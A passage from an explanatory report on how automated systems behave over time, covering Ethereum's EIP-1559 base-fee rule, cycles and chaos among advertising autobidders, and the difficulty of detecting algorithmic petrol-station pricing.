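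More recent blocks seem to vary less. According to *Boost+* (2026), the median block in each month from January 2025 to June 2026 used between 45.0% and 48.4% of the limit, and three-quarters of blocks used less than 68%. If blocks had usually alternated between full and empty, about half of them would have been nearly full. These figures don't test the theorem about averages, because the average can be above half the limit while the median is below it.

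A long-run average also doesn't limit how much work could arrive in the next hour. Babaioff and Nisan (2025), in *On the Welfare of EIP-1559 with Patient Bidders*, prove a bound for any run of consecutive blocks under an exponential version of the rule, which Ethereum's formula approximates. If the highest and lowest possible fees differ by a factor of 1,000, no run can exceed its total target by more than about 56 blocks' worth of gas. The average excess is therefore at most 19% over an hour and 0.8% over a day.

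Users can also suffer from short-run behaviour that doesn't show in the average. In August 2021, a rush of buyers pushed the average price offered for gas from 41 to 1,360 gwei within two blocks. The base fee can rise by at most 12.5% per block, so it would take 30 full blocks, or more than six minutes, to rise by the same factor. Until the fee catches up, users compete by offering tips to block creators. One creator earned about 46 ether from a single block, when the usual reward was about 2.

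How much this matters depends on whether users can wait. Babaioff and Nisan show that if users can wait and no transaction is too large, the exponential rule, given a limited number of extra blocks, achieves at least 88% of the greatest possible total value. If every transaction loses its value unless it enters the next block, any rule that relies on past prices can fail badly in the worst case.

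### Automatic bidders in advertising auctions

An advertiser that uses automatic bidding sets a goal, such as getting as many purchases as possible at an average cost of no more than $2 each, and a program called an autobidder adjusts each bid. The autobidder usually multiplies the estimated value of every advertising slot by the same multiplier, m, and bids the result.

The best multiplier is often above 1, even in a second-price auction. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an autobidder that bids its true values wins slots worth 8 in total and pays 7. If it multiplies all its bids by 7/6, it also wins a slot worth 7 at a price of 8. It then pays 15 for slots worth 15, which still meets its goal of paying no more than the slots are worth.

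Each autobidder raises its multiplier while it has money to spare and lowers it when it is overspending:

$$\frac{dm_i}{dt} = U_i(m)$$

Here $U_i$ is the value that bidder $i$ wins minus what it pays. The other bidders' multipliers affect $U_i$ by changing the prices, so each bidder's best multiplier changes as the others adjust theirs.

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two autobidders always settle if their multipliers stay bounded and each slot is a tiny part of the total, though where they settle may depend on where they start. With three autobidders, simulations produced a cycle. When the first bids more, the second has to pay more for its slot and cuts its bids. The third then pays less and bids more, which raises the first bidder's costs and makes it cut its bids.

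The researchers then simulated larger groups in which each bidder raises the costs of the next.

| Autobidders | Arrangement | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ring | a repeating cycle |
| 4 | ring | settle at one of two points |
| 5 | ring | a repeating cycle |
| 9 | three linked rings of three | two cycles whose combination never exactly repeats |

In a ring with an even number of bidders, high and low multipliers can alternate all the way round, but with an odd number, two neighbours would have to be both high or both low. Adding a fourth bidder to the ring of three therefore makes the system converge again, and adding a fifth stops it from converging. The number of agents alone doesn't determine whether such a system settles.

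Paes Leme and colleagues also tested prices that depended partly on the winner's own bid. In one example, this made the swings smaller, and they stopped once the winner's own bid made up more than about 15% of the price. If winners pay their full bid, autobidders that follow this bidding rule always settle at a multiplier of 1. However, one multiplier for every slot may no longer be the best strategy in that kind of auction, so advertisers might switch to programs that behave differently.

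Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* that the same equation can produce less predictable motion. They prove that suitably arranged autobidders can imitate a broad class of other systems as closely as desired, including Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaos. In their simulation of the imitated circuit, small differences doubled about every five units of time. The construction needs carefully chosen slots and minimum prices, so it doesn't show that chaos is common.

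Much simpler markets become chaotic if autobidders adjust in large steps. Suppose that two autobidders each value one slot at 2 and the other at 1, and prefer different slots. If they start with the same multiplier m and learn at rate η, one version of the rule changes it to

$$m\,e^{\eta(2-m)}$$

When η is below 1, the multiplier converges to 2 if it starts nearby. At η = 1.1 it alternates between about 1 and 3, and Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it is chaotic when η is at least 1.61. If the autobidders never bid below their true values, the chaos disappears, but they still alternate between two multipliers.

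Some guarantees hold despite this instability. Under the continuous rule, a bidder's average surplus over a period is the change in its multiplier divided by the length of the period. If the multiplier stays between 0 and 3, then after 1,000 units of time the bidder has overspent by an average of at most 0.003 per unit of time. Anagnostides and colleagues also cite proofs that some closely related rules, whether or not they converge, achieve at least half the greatest possible total value, with each bidder's value capped at what it can pay.

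The seller's revenue is less secure. In the market with two slots, average revenue stayed at its equilibrium level even when the multipliers were chaotic. In another example, with a single autobidder and minimum prices, chaos left both average revenue and the total value to advertisers far below their equilibrium levels.

Neither paper shows how often live auctions behave in these ways. Both rely on proofs and simulations, and assume that the slots, their values and the advertisers' goals stay the same. In a live auction all of these change, so a cycle in an advertiser's bids could come from its customers' daily habits rather than competition between autobidders.

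### Private algorithms and changing conditions

Anyone can read Ethereum's fee rule and check a theorem about it against every block, but companies rarely disclose how they set prices. In *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) cite this secrecy as a main reason for the lack of earlier evidence on pricing software. It is uncertain even which vendors supplied the stations in their study. A German trade magazine reported that a2i's software had been available to stations since the summer of 2017, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in the German market.

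The researchers also couldn't determine whether competing stations used the same program. If they did, a vendor that sees data from all its customers could coordinate their prices, and a regulator could deal with that vendor directly. If the stations used different programs that each learned separately to avoid undercutting, there would be no single vendor coordinating prices for a regulator to deal with. Clark and Ershov therefore propose that competition authorities take a census of the software.

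Conditions can change before a system reaches its long-run behaviour. *Layer-2 Adoption and Ethereum Mainnet Congestion* (2025) finds that Ethereum's median fee fell sharply after a 2024 upgrade that gave secondary networks a separate space for their data. Someone who saw only the fees might have mistaken the drop for the system settling at a new equilibrium by itself. Petrol stations likewise face new competitors, taxes and software versions.

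A longer record helps only while conditions stay the same, and even then it can't prove that behaviour will continue. Simulated agents in random games sometimes changed abruptly after long calm or chaotic periods, and the two million blocks in the Ethereum study don't by themselves rule out such a change. The average there is expected to stay near its target because of a proof, which depends on a rule that the network enforces. Nobody outside the companies knows the rule that the petrol stations' programs follow, and six months of higher margins can't show whether those programs had finished learning.
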